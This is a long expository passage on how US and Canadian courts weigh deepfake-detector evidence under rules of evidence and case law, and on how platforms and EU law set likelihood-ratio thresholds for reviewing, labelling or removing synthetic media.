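When a party offers a disputed recording in a US court, the judge may have to decide whether the jury can hear the recording and whether it can hear about a detector's result. The rules for admitting the recording are much easier to satisfy than the rules for admitting the detector's result.

### The recording and the detector

To authenticate a recording under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering it (the proponent) needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the proponent says it is. One witness who recognises the voice is often enough, even if the judge doubts that witness. If the opponent insists that the voice is a clone, the jury usually decides who is right.

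Under Rule 702, the party offering expert testimony must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Federal judges assess a method using the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Some states keep the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires that scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method.

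A forged voicemail can therefore reach the jury on one witness's testimony, while the detector result that would expose it needs an expert and perhaps a hearing. This looks unfair to the party the voicemail is used against, but a looser admissibility standard for detector results would let in results like the one people cited against Netanyahu's café video.

The "more likely than not" standard in Rule 702 applies to whether the testimony is reliable, not to whether the recording is synthetic. Testimony reporting a likelihood ratio (LR) of 3 could therefore meet the standard if tests show that the system's LRs neither overstate nor understate the evidence by much, but an LR of 10,000 from an untested system should not.

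### Would a detector pass *Daubert*?

*AI Takes the Stand*, a guide by the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz, lists the *Daubert* factors: whether experts can test the method and have done so, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, whether it has a known or potential error rate, and whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it.

An examiner who had followed the voice comparison consensus could show the judge test results for files of known origin that resemble the disputed one, including fakes from generators that were absent from the detector's training data. A customer of a closed commercial tool could do part of this by submitting a few hundred known files and counting the mistakes. But the customer could not show which files the vendor had used for training, so the test might include some of them and overstate the tool's accuracy. The vendor might also have updated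 the software since the tool analysed the disputed file.

The second factor is a problem even for open systems. Researchers have published and compared the formulas that turn scores into LRs, but few studies have applied them to synthetic media. If a vendor keeps its method secret, reviewers have little to examine beyond the tool's results.

The error rate causes the most confusion, because an LR system has no single error rate. In the bell-curve example, 16% of authentic files get an LR above 1, which is misleading evidence. A judge who took 16% as the error rate might well exclude the system. But only 0.6% of authentic files get an LR of 20 or more. If the disputed file has an LR of 20, the judge should ask for that second figure, because it is the share of authentic test files that looked at least as synthetic as the disputed one. An examiner can read it off a Tippett plot.

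For a finding of "authentic", the corresponding figure is the share of synthetic files with an LR at least as low as the one in the case. But a forger may have used a generator that was not in the test, so a judge could reasonably decide that the same detector satisfies this factor when it supports "synthetic" and fails it when it supports "authentic".

A vendor's overall accuracy figure is a poor guide to how often a detector will err on other material. One speech detector had an equal error rate of 0.21% on one benchmark but labelled 78.7% of the genuine recordings in another collection as synthetic. A court that accepted 0.21% as the known error rate would have understated the rate of false positives on the second collection by a factor of several hundred.

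Many forensic scientists accept LRs as a way to state the strength of evidence, but there is no comparable agreement about any particular detector. Under *Frye*, that lack of agreement could decide whether a detector's results are admitted. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in Washington, which follows *Frye*, the defence offered a phone video that an expert had enhanced with AI software. The judge excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) reports that the judge also weighed the danger that the enhanced version would capture the jury's attention.

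*Puloka* concerned software that changes a video, but the choice of community would also matter for a detector, which examines one. Machine-learning researchers might accept a detector because of its benchmark results, while forensic examiners, who are probably the relevant community in a courtroom, still tend to use such tools for screening.

Judges can protect a vendor's trade secrets by sealing records, issuing protective orders and reviewing material privately (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2026). Secrecy is therefore a weak reason for a vendor to withhold its detector's test results and version history, which an opposing expert can use without seeing the source code.

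The factors are not a checklist, however. In *United States v. Sterlingov* (2024), a money-laundering case, the judge admitted proprietary software's analysis of cryptocurrency transactions even though nobody had compiled an error rate for the software. Morvillo Abramowitz takes the case as a sign that computer evidence can be admitted without meeting every factor. A judge could treat a detector the same way, but one ruling about tracing payments is limited evidence that judges will.

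An expert must do more than repeat software's output. In the bankruptcy case *In re Celsius Network* (2023), the judge excluded an AI-written valuation report because it did not cite the data behind its conclusions and the expert had not reviewed the source material. An examiner who reports a detector's score without knowing how it was calibrated would be open to a similar objection.

### Software that already reports likelihood ratios

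US courts have the most experience with LRs from probabilistic genotyping, in which software compares a person's DNA with a mixture from several people. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a gun possession case, the software calculated that the DNA on the gun was 49 million times more likely if the defendant had contributed to it than if he had not. The trial judge excluded the result, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. It relied partly on a study of people known not to have contributed to a mixture, in which the software wrongly supported including them about 1% of the time, mostly with low LRs.

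The Third Circuit applied the same *Daubert* factors to genotyping software in *United States v. Anderson* (2026). According to Morvillo Abramowitz, courts have found such software reliable where experts could test its output against other genotyping programs, error rates could be calculated, and other courts had already admitted it.

Detectors of synthetic media could meet the second of these conditions, at least for false positives. Agreement between detectors would be less reassuring than agreement between DNA programs, because detectors trained on similar fakes can make the same mistakes. Past admission is a weak reason to admit evidence from either technology, since a court can rely on an earlier careless ruling without any new data.

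In the English case *R v T* (2010), a footwear examiner had used a likelihood ratio of about 100 to conclude there was moderate support for the view that the defendant's trainers had left marks at a murder scene. The examiner's report did not disclose the calculation. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and held that the data on how common such shoes were did not justify using a mathematical formula. It distinguished footwear from DNA, for which reliable statistics exist.

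Many forensic statisticians criticised the ruling, because an examiner who drops the formula still has to judge how common the shoes are but no longer shows how. But the court's complaint about data does apply to detectors, which lack reliable statistics on the generators in use. The best answer is the kind of test that helped in *Gissantaner*. If a laboratory runs the whole system on files of known origin, the judge can see how often its LRs mislead without relying on the formula alone, though the value of the test depends on the choice of files.

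### A printout without an expert

Rule 702 does not clearly apply if no expert testifies, so a party might try to avoid it by offering a detector's printout through the police officer who ran the software. A committee of judges and lawyers that advises on the federal evidence rules has drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the May 2026 version (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*), a party offering such AI output would have to meet the reliability requirements of Rule 702, notify the other side and, except in exceptional circumstances, provide an expert.

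The committee's draft note resembles the recommendations for voice comparison. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether the process has been validated "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". They should also ask whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether the opposing party has received enough information about it.

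Many detectors are neural networks whose individual scores nobody can fully explain. Under the draft note, a judge should usually find such a process unreliable, but an expert can overcome this by showing how developers trained the system and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. This seems a sensible compromise, because a convincing explanation of one score may still be wrong, and a test on several hundred suitable files is harder to dispute.

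The committee published an earlier version in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The Department of Justice argued that the problem was not occurring in practice. Nicole Owens, a federal defender in Idaho, disagreed in a letter included in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Owens wrote that police witnesses already present results from software they cannot explain, and that trial judges often rule on these results without writing an opinion. If so, the small number of reported cases is poor evidence that courts are checking such software.

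### How strong must the evidence of a deepfake be?

The same committee has drafted Rule 901(c) for recordings that one party calls deepfakes. It has two steps:

1. The opponent must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part.
2. If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must show the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

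Neither step has a specified likelihood ratio (LR), but we can calculate what each would require. Both use a threshold of 50% probability, or posterior odds of 1 to 1, so the LR needed to reach it equals the prior odds that the item is authentic. The steps differ in whose estimate of those prior odds applies.

Suppose that, from all the evidence except the detector's result, reasonable jurors could put the probability that a recording is fake anywhere between 2% and 20%, and the judge puts it at 10%. The opponent passes the first step if the most suspicious reasonable juror could find the recording fake. The second step depends on the judge's own view. Under the present Rule 901, by contrast, the judge excludes the recording only if no reasonable juror could find it authentic.

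| Decision | Prior probability of a fake | LR for "synthetic" required |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry (draft rule, first step) | 20% | More than 4 |
| Exclude, if the proponent adds no evidence (draft rule, second step) | 10% | At least 9 |
| Exclude under the present rule | 2% | At least 49 |

The example detector's "synthetic" label, with an LR of 18, would open an inquiry and raise the judge's probability of a fake from 10% to 67%. The proponent would then need further evidence favouring authenticity by a factor of more than 2 to get the recording admitted. Under the present rule, the judge would admit the recording anyway, because a juror who started with a 2% probability of a fake would end at only 27%. Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts rules for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, also argues in the committee's papers that the present standard gives even a well-supported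 deepfake claim little effect on admissibility.

The required LR depends heavily on the prior. If the original file survives and two people overheard the call, the judge might start with a 1% probability that the recording is fake, and the detector would need an LR of 99 to justify exclusion. If the recording came from an anonymous account just before trial, the judge might start at 50%, and with any LR above 1 the proponent would need more evidence of authenticity. A laboratory therefore cannot certify that a detector meets the Rule 901(c) standard for every case.

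In the earlier example, a result of "86% fake" corresponded to a likelihood ratio of about 6. A judge who started with a 10% probability that the video was fake would raise it only to about 40% on that evidence. That is below the 50% threshold, so the judge would admit the video, even though "86% fake" appears to exceed the threshold by itself.

Many current detectors would have difficulty even at the first step. The average error rates of the ten image detectors tested on pictures that had circulated online imply an LR of about 2.4 for the label "synthetic", less than the 4 in this example. The opponent could still add other evidence, such as a missing original or a gap in the file's history.

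At the second step, an "authentic" label is weak evidence for the proponent if the forger may have used a new generator. According to the draft note, testimony from someone with knowledge of the item will not ordinarily be enough either, because that person may believe a deepfake is genuine. If a friend would recognise the speaker in 95% of genuine recordings and 80% of good clones, the friend's recognition favours authenticity by a factor of only about 1.2. The phone with the original file would usually be much better evidence.

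The draft rule covers only fabrication by generative AI, so the opponent's likelihood ratio should compare a recording fabricated that way with an authentic recording that has had ordinary processing. The committee is considering whether the rule should cover all AI, but neither version would cover a forger who splices real sentences together by hand, without AI.

Another possible weakness of the draft is that a judge could probably rely on a detector result that Rule 702 would keep from the jury. The judge decides the second step under Rule 104(a), where the only binding evidence rules are those on privilege. An unvalidated score might then keep out a genuine recording, so judges should ask for the same validation at this step.

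### Why the committee is waiting

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed judges about deepfake challenges. Of the 931 who responded, 15 had encountered one. The response rate was 45%, and two-thirds of the 15 had seen only one challenge in 2024 and 2025, according to a news page from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Most of the cases were civil.

The survey counted challenges, so it missed fakes that nobody questioned. One judge who responded described a Texas case in which a confidential informant had given the government fabricated recordings. The recordings led to an indictment, which the government later dropped, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) cautions that nobody has established that generative AI produced the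 recordings. A rule that applies only after an opponent challenges evidence would not have helped until someone had a reason to challenge the recordings, however they were made.

At its May 2026 meeting, the committee decided not to send either draft for public comment. Furman, who chairs it, reports that it saw no present need for Rule 901(c) because there were so few cases, but wanted a text ready in case that changed. It also wanted technology experts to examine both drafts. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains that the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rules were necessary and how to make them workable. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) dates the committee's meeting to 15 October.

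The next day, IBTimes UK reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could make it harder for US courts to establish whether recordings are genuine. Even so, neither draft is in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

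### What judges have done with suspected deepfakes

Even without a special rule, most judges have demanded some evidence before taking a deepfake claim seriously. In *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never found the device that made the video. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 9 October 2026 and held that speculation did not raise a genuine question about authenticity.

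In February 2026, New York's highest court ruled in *Matter of M.S.* on videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The judges held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The majority noted that a person who had held the videos had technical skills. It gave little weight to the match between the room in the videos and the real one, because forgers often start from real pictures. The dissenters objected that any party could now claim without evidence that a video was a deepfake and force the other side to disprove it.

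The majority was right that a matching room can be weak evidence of authenticity. A forger with photographs of the room would reproduce the furniture, so the match has an LR close to 1 if the alternative is such a forger. The LR is much higher if the alternative is a forger who had never seen the room. But this weakens only one piece of evidence for authenticity. It does not make forgery likely, and a person's technical skill is weak evidence that they committed it. The dissenters seem to have the better argument on that point, and the first step of draft Rule 901(c) would adopt their position.

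Other evidence can make a voice clone very unlikely without any detector. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal case in Virginia, a caller using a false name made derogatory statements about a man to his employer. The man recognised the voice as Burnley's. Burnley, a former neighbour who had agreed to a settlement with him, suggested that someone had cloned his voice. eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* reports that the judge accepted the recording as authentic in March 2026 on the basis of two sworn declarations. The judge then attributed the call to Burnley, who had made similar accusations to a previous employer and declined to deny under oath that the voice was his.

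Voice recognition alone would have done little to rule out a good clone. The earlier accusations were stronger evidence, because an unknown forger would have needed both a copy of Burnley's voice and a reason to repeat his complaints. Such evidence may do more to settle a case than any detector with a likelihood ratio of 18.

Two other federal rulings in 2026 show how much effort courts can spend on an unsupported claim. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a plaintiff claimed that a casino and the Las Vegas police had inserted fake speech into footage, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt. The judge watched the footage privately and considered declarations from the police and the casino, including a forensic analyst's report, before rejecting the claim. In *United States v. Martinez*, the judge refused to let a defendant inspect wiretap equipment but left him free to tell the jury that the recordings were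 fake. Capra criticises that result because a rule like 901(c) is meant to keep bare claims of manipulation away from juries.

A judge may not need software to detect a crude fake. In *Mendones*, the judge compared the suspect videos with a genuine one of the same witness and found that the accent, gestures and facial expressions differed and the mouth did not match the words. The judge dismissed the case as a sanction. The comparison worked because the forgery was poor and a genuine video was available, so the case does not show how well judges could detect a good fake.

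Prosecutions for making deepfakes reverse the burden, so the government has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an item is synthetic. In September 2026, a New Hampshire jury acquitted an influencer in the state's first such prosecution. In *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, Sandle (2026) links the acquittal to the difficulty of proving that AI generated something, but the verdict does not establish why the jury had doubts. The law sets no number for reasonable doubt, but a juror who wanted 99% certainty and started at even odds would need a likelihood ratio (LR) of 99. A juror who started at a 10% probability would need an LR of 891, which is more than most published tests of detectors could support.

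As reported, none of these rulings depended on a detector's score. Judges relied on witnesses, the history of the files, comparison with genuine material and their own viewing of the material. The first court to weigh a detector's likelihood ratio (LR) will therefore have to draw on cases about DNA and voice comparison.

### Canada's guidance for judges

Canadian courts have also rejected unsupported claims of manipulation. CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026) describes *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario man on trial for assaulting and obstructing a police officer suggested that footage from the officer's body camera and car was altered or even a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy. The judge accepted without proof that deepfakes are widespread, but did not accept that anyone had manipulated this footage. In *R. v. Cheng*, another Ontario judge held that courts should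 be careful in deciding how much weight to give electronic records because they could have been manipulated.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, released guidance on digital evidence on 20 October 2026. It includes checklists for suspected AI evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidance is not binding, but it addresses detectors more directly than the US drafts do. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), the Council considers commercial detectors useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether something is real, especially high-quality video. Judges may treat a result only as an aid, and a party relying on one should explain the method and its error rates through an expert.

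An LR fits that position better than a label such as "manipulated" does. The Council also warns that technology can seem more precise than it is. If the test data could support only "a few hundred", reporting an LR of 4,812 would risk the same false precision as reporting "86% fake".

Under the guidance, judges should also keep questions about a file separate from questions about what it shows. Storage logs can help prove that nobody changed a file after it was saved, but not that its content was real. If a forger saved a deepfake to a phone, the logs would look the same as for a genuine recording, so they have an LR of about 1 for distinguishing between the two. A detector could in principle fill this gap because it examines the content, but Canadian courts do not yet have a tool that does so dependably. The one that Loriggio describes gave no useful answer in either of its first two real-life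 trials.

The Council also warns judges against relying on their own eyes, because the flaws that expose today's deepfakes may disappear. It encourages early disclosure and the preservation of original files when a dispute about authenticity is foreseeable. This is good advice however detectors develop, because an examiner who has the original file can choose authentic test files that match it. If the examiner has only a copy that has passed through several apps, they have to guess how it was processed.

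Ontario may soon go beyond guidance and adopt rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted the rules and that the text is expected in November 2026.

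## How should platforms act on evidential strength?

A court can take months to decide whether one recording is genuine, while a platform handles millions of files a day. Most of those files are authentic, so even if a detector has a low false positive rate, half of the files it flags can be authentic.

### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose people upload 10 million files to a platform in a day, and 1% of them, or 100,000, are synthetic. The platform's detector catches 90% of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 1% of the authentic ones. It therefore flags 90,000 synthetic files and 99,000 authentic ones, so only 48% of its flags are correct.

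The flag has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, but authentic files outnumber synthetic ones by 99 to 1. Catching more fakes would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct, which would be about 50% even if the detector caught all 100,000. If it instead cut its false positive rate to 0.1%, it would flag only 9,900 authentic files, and 90% of its flags would be correct.

### A different threshold for each action

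Under the decision rule given earlier, the platform should act on a file when its LR exceeds the prior odds that the file is authentic multiplied by how many times worse a false positive is than a miss. If wrongly labelling an authentic video is five times as bad as leaving a synthetic one unlabelled, the threshold is 99 × 5 = 495. A file with that LR has an 83% probability of being synthetic. The flag's average LR of 90 is far below the threshold, although some files with very high scores may have LRs above 495.

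The cost of a false positive depends on what the platform does next. Sending an authentic video to a reviewer wastes a few minutes. A public label suggests to viewers that the video's maker may be deceiving them, and removal silences the maker altogether. Suppose the platform sets the cost ratio at 0.1 for review, 5 for a label and 50 for removal. The LR then has to exceed these values:

| Upload | Prior odds that it is authentic | Review | Label | Removal |
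|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99 to 1 | 9.9 | 495 | 4,950 |
| Found by searching for a risky subject | 8.3 to 1 | 0.83 | 42 | 415 |
| From an account with a record of fakes | 1 to 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 50 |

For an ordinary upload, an LR of 90 justifies only review, and an LR of 1,000 justifies a label but not removal. An LR of 90 is enough for a label if the video is on a risky subject, and for all three actions if it comes from the suspect account. A threshold below 1 means the platform should review the file unless the detector gives some evidence that the file is authentic.

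The odds in the middle row come from a real sample in *Drowning in AI Slop*. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", examined 400 of the results and judged 43 to be deepfakes. In the last row, reviewers have confirmed that half of the account's earlier videos were synthetic.

Negroni and colleagues write the rule in logarithms, which makes it easy to update. The threshold for labelling an ordinary upload is then ln 5 + ln 99 = 1.6 + 4.6 = 6.2. When a war begins and the odds fall to 8.3 to 1, only the second term changes, to 2.1, and the threshold drops to 3.7. Staff can make this change in minutes without modifying the detector.

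Lowering the threshold is safe only if the LRs are still correct for the new material. Detectors did little better than guessing on the fake crisis videos described earlier, so a reported LR of 90 may be far too high for footage of a war. The prior also has to come from something other than the detector. If a detector keeps flagging genuine recordings from someone's phone and the platform counts those flags in the account's record, each false positive makes the next one more likely to lead to a label.

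Detectors probably can't meet the removal threshold for ordinary uploads, an LR of 4,950. By the rule of thumb used earlier, supporting that LR takes about 5,000 independent authentic test files. A large platform could collect that many, but ordinary software faults may well affect more than 1 file in 5,000.

Review alone doesn't solve the problem either. If each of the 189,000 flagged files took three minutes, the platform would need almost 1,200 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers also have to find new evidence, because looking at the detector's score again adds none. If a reviewer traces a video to an older genuine recording that someone has altered, that finding might provide an independent LR of 10, which would raise the total from 90 to 900 and justify a label.

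### Measuring prevalence and checking calibration

A platform can estimate how common synthetic files are from the share of uploads that its detector flags:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of fakes caught − false positive rate)

In the example, the formula gives a prevalence of (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 1%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate is actually 1.5% and the platform assumes 1%, the formula gives a prevalence of about 1.6%.

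It is safer to have people closely examine a random sample of uploads. If they find 100 synthetic files among 10,000, the 95% interval for the prevalence is about 0.8% to 1.2%. The true prevalence is probably higher, since people miss good fakes. The annotators in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues had considerable experience with AI-generated content, but their agreement before discussion was only moderate to substantial. They also called a post synthetic only if they saw clear signs.

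The platform can use a similar sample to check calibration. Suppose it takes 1,000 ordinary uploads with a reported LR of about 99. With prior odds of 99 to 1 against a fake, about half of them should be synthetic. If careful checks find that only 200 are, the posterior odds are 1 to 4, and the correct LR is 99 / 4, or about 25. The platform should then recalibrate the detector before it labels anything else at that level.

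This method doesn't work for findings of "authentic". If the detector reports an LR of 1/100 for a group of uploads, only about 1 in 10,000 of them should be synthetic, and reviewers would have to examine a very large number to find any. The platform could instead take files that it knows are synthetic, such as the output of its own AI tools, strip their metadata, compress them as its users do and run the detector on them. The results would cover only the generators in the test, so the platform would have to add new ones as they appeared.

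### What the large platforms do

As of late 2026, the large platforms rely mainly on provenance records and what users tell them. Rijsbosch and colleagues compared the policies of four platforms in August and tested them in September by uploading 17 pictures and videos from ten AI tools. The last column shows how many uploads had an automatic label after 24 hours.

| Platform | Signals it names for automatic labels | What creators must disclose | Labelled |
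|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Meta's own AI tools, industry-standard signals | Realistic AI video and audio, but not images | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | Its own AI effects, C2PA metadata | Realistic scenes or people that AI made or significantly edited | 10 of 17 |
| X | None | Nothing | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | Its own AI tools, C2PA metadata, an internal detection system | Photorealistic content that AI made or meaningfully altered | 5 of 8 |

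Fifteen of the 17 files had a machine-readable signal that free tools could find, so the platforms missed many fakes they could have recognised without a detector. The platforms still did better than in an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which used different files and found that Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads. The platforms also stripped most of the signals from the files, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read. Someone who downloads a fake from one platform and posts it on another may therefore remove its provenance record without meaning to.

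Labels were less common on real posts than in the upload test. Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes found with the risky search words had one. Platforms also seldom removed deepfakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 75 in their full sample of 500 posts, and four of them had disappeared two to four weeks later.

YouTube comes closest to matching its actions to the strength of the evidence. Its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced that from May 2026 YouTube would label a video if its systems detected significant photorealistic use of AI and the creator had not disclosed any. A creator who disagrees can remove the label unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that it is fully AI-generated. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* says that creators also cannot change a label applied after a manual review. The label alone does not affect recommendations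 or advertising income.

Letting creators remove a label makes a false positive less harmful, so the platform can use a lower threshold. Suppose it labelled all 189,000 flagged uploads in the example, and creators removed 80% of the wrong labels and 30% of the correct ones. Then 63,000 correct labels and 19,800 wrong ones would remain, raising the share that are correct from 48% to 76%. But the 27,000 correct labels that creators removed would probably include those on the most deceptive videos. A platform could reduce this problem by sending a video to a reviewer when its creator removes the label and its LR or audience is large.

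The permanent labels rest on stronger evidence, but they can mislead even when the AI tool's record is accurate. In 2024 Meta labelled pictures "Made with AI" when their metadata recorded the use of AI tools. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching, and in July of that year Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new wording is a weaker claim, but it also gives viewers less information about whether the pictured event happened.

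YouTube's disclosure rules deal with this problem by exempting minor changes, such as beauty filters, background blur and sharpening. They also exempt creators who clone their own voice for dubbing. A detector could correctly find synthetic speech in a dubbed video that needs no label. The platform therefore has to calibrate its detector on whether a video needs a label under its rules, and include blurred, sharpened and dubbed videos among the items that should not get one.

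Labels on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube can show which signal they are based on, and those on Instagram and TikTok also distinguish creators' disclosures from the platform's own findings. This gives viewers some idea of how strong the evidence is. But some labels on Instagram and YouTube appear only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

### What the records leave out

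The platforms' public records contain very little about wrong labels or appeals. EU law requires large platforms to submit the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not filter it for labelling decisions by any of the four platforms. Only Instagram's entries allowed a useful breakdown for synthetic media, and 99.97% of the decisions in that category were to remove or demote the content. These entries cannot show how often a platform labels authentic posts or reverses a label.

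The audit provides only limited evidence. Five posts had a platform's AI label although the annotators had spent a long time on each and found no clear signs of AI. These posts may have been excellent fakes or authentic posts that were wrongly labelled.

Publishing the number of successful appeals would help, but it would not give the false positive rate. Many people never appeal, and some who do are lying. A platform could publish a better figure by having reviewers check a random sample of its labels each month and reporting the results separately for labels based on metadata, watermarks and detectors.

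### The Oversight Board's cases

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has generally preferred labeling deceptive media to removing it. AllSides' *Oversight Board orders Meta to label AI-edited videos of politicians* (2024) describes an early case about a video edited to make President Biden appear to touch his granddaughter inappropriately. The Board let the video stay up but called for labels on such material. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports a later decision about an altered protest video that about 100,000 people had seen. The Board again agreed that the post could stay up but thought Meta should have added a "High-Risk" label.

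The most detailed decision is the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, from March 2026. In June 2025 a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted a fake video of destroyed buildings in Haifa, Israel, with the words "Live now". The post received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, and an automated system sent it to fact-checkers, but nobody reviewed it. At the time, Meta could automatically add its "AI info" label only to still images. Its stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", required a decision by an in-house policy team.

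Meta's test for the stronger labels has two parts, which correspond to different parts of the decision rule. The content must create a "particularly high risk" of misleading the public on an important matter, which relates to the harm a miss would do. There must also be reliable indicators that someone created or altered it digitally, which relates to the LR. The Board judged that the Haifa video met both parts. The video showed unrealistic white birds, and the news agency AFP had already identified a very similar video as AI-generated. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post unlabelled and told the company to apply these labels much more often, with help from automated systems.

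Meta had activated its crisis protocol for the conflict, but its automated systems kept their existing models and thresholds. Under the decision rule, this is a mistake if fakes become more common during a war, because more videos would then deserve a label even if the LR of every video stayed the same.

The Board did not ask Meta to remove the video, because the video was unlikely to contribute to imminent violence. Meta's labels do not reduce a post's reach, although users who try to share it may see a warning. Some Board members wanted Meta to also demote such videos or stop recommending them during armed conflicts. Demotion would fit between labeling and removal in the table above, with a threshold between theirs.

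Meta seems to have improved its automatic labelling since then. In the September test, Instagram labelled six of the eight AI videos. But the company still faces disputes about when to label. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, hundreds of users reported an apparently AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, and Meta decided that it needed no AI label. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, told the Board that Meta should label a post whenever there is a reasonable risk that it will mislead a significant part of the public. A better detector would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about how much harm it does to leave an AI video unlabelled.

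The Board does not always leave such videos up. On 17 September 2026, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI-generated video of a female campaigner (Meta, *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner*, 2026).

### What EU law asks for

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generators must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and people or organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose it. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, which may cover many social media users. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

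Platforms' own duties come mainly from another law, the Digital Services Act. It requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections, and lists prominent marking of realistic fakes as one possible measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that neither the law nor its public guidance specifies how platforms should handle mislabelling or which detection methods to use.

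The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in final form in June, is a voluntary way to comply with Article 50. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among those that signed the part for providers (European Commission, 2026). Providers that sign must generally add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, audio and video, and offer a tool that checks for these marks.

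The final code requires these tools to indicate, as far as technically feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark, forensic detection or another method. It does not require them to give a confidence level, although an earlier draft asked for tools that let users check content "with confidence scores", according to PYMNTS. Signatories must measure and report error rates, including on content that their own systems did not make.

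Dropping the scores probably did little harm, because the draft's phrase could have covered the undefined percentages that vendors already report. The error rates are more useful. Suppose a tool finds the watermark in 95% of a generator's images and in 1 of every 100,000 other images. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 95,000. If cropping reduces the detection rate to 40%, a positive result still has a likelihood ratio of 40,000, but a negative result favours another origin by a factor of only 1.7. A platform could act on the positive result automatically but should give the negative one almost no weight.

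Those figures hold only if nobody has copied the watermark onto a genuine image. A forger could do this to discredit real footage, and a permanent label would then help the forger. The code requires signatories to test for such copying.

The code treats detectors that work without marks much more cautiously. It makes them optional, describes them as "not deemed mature enough" to meet the legal requirements, and allows providers to restrict access to the results to verified experts. The experiments described earlier support that caution for results shown to the public. A platform can still use such a detector to choose files for review, for which an LR of 10 is enough.

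Signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared access method. If they succeed, a platform could check an upload for every signatory's watermark instead of mainly its own.

### How people read the labels

Even correct labels can mislead people. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But participants also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made images. They seem to have treated a label as evidence that the claim was false, and its absence as evidence that the claim was true.

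The absence of a label is very weak evidence that a post is not a deepfake. In the sample of 400 posts on risky subjects, 11% were deepfakes, and platforms had labelled a third of those. If they had labelled no other posts, 29 of the remaining 386 would be deepfakes, so a viewer who sees no label should lower the probability of a deepfake only from 11% to about 7.5%. That probability does not cover false claims illustrated with real photographs, which an AI label was never meant to catch.

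*Unspectacular Feed* distinguishes labels that describe how a post was made from labels that warn it could mislead. In the research it reviews, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Warnings of harm did more to discourage sharing. A detector can provide evidence of how a video was made, but whether the video is likely to mislead depends on its caption and context, so a platform needs other evidence before it adds a warning.

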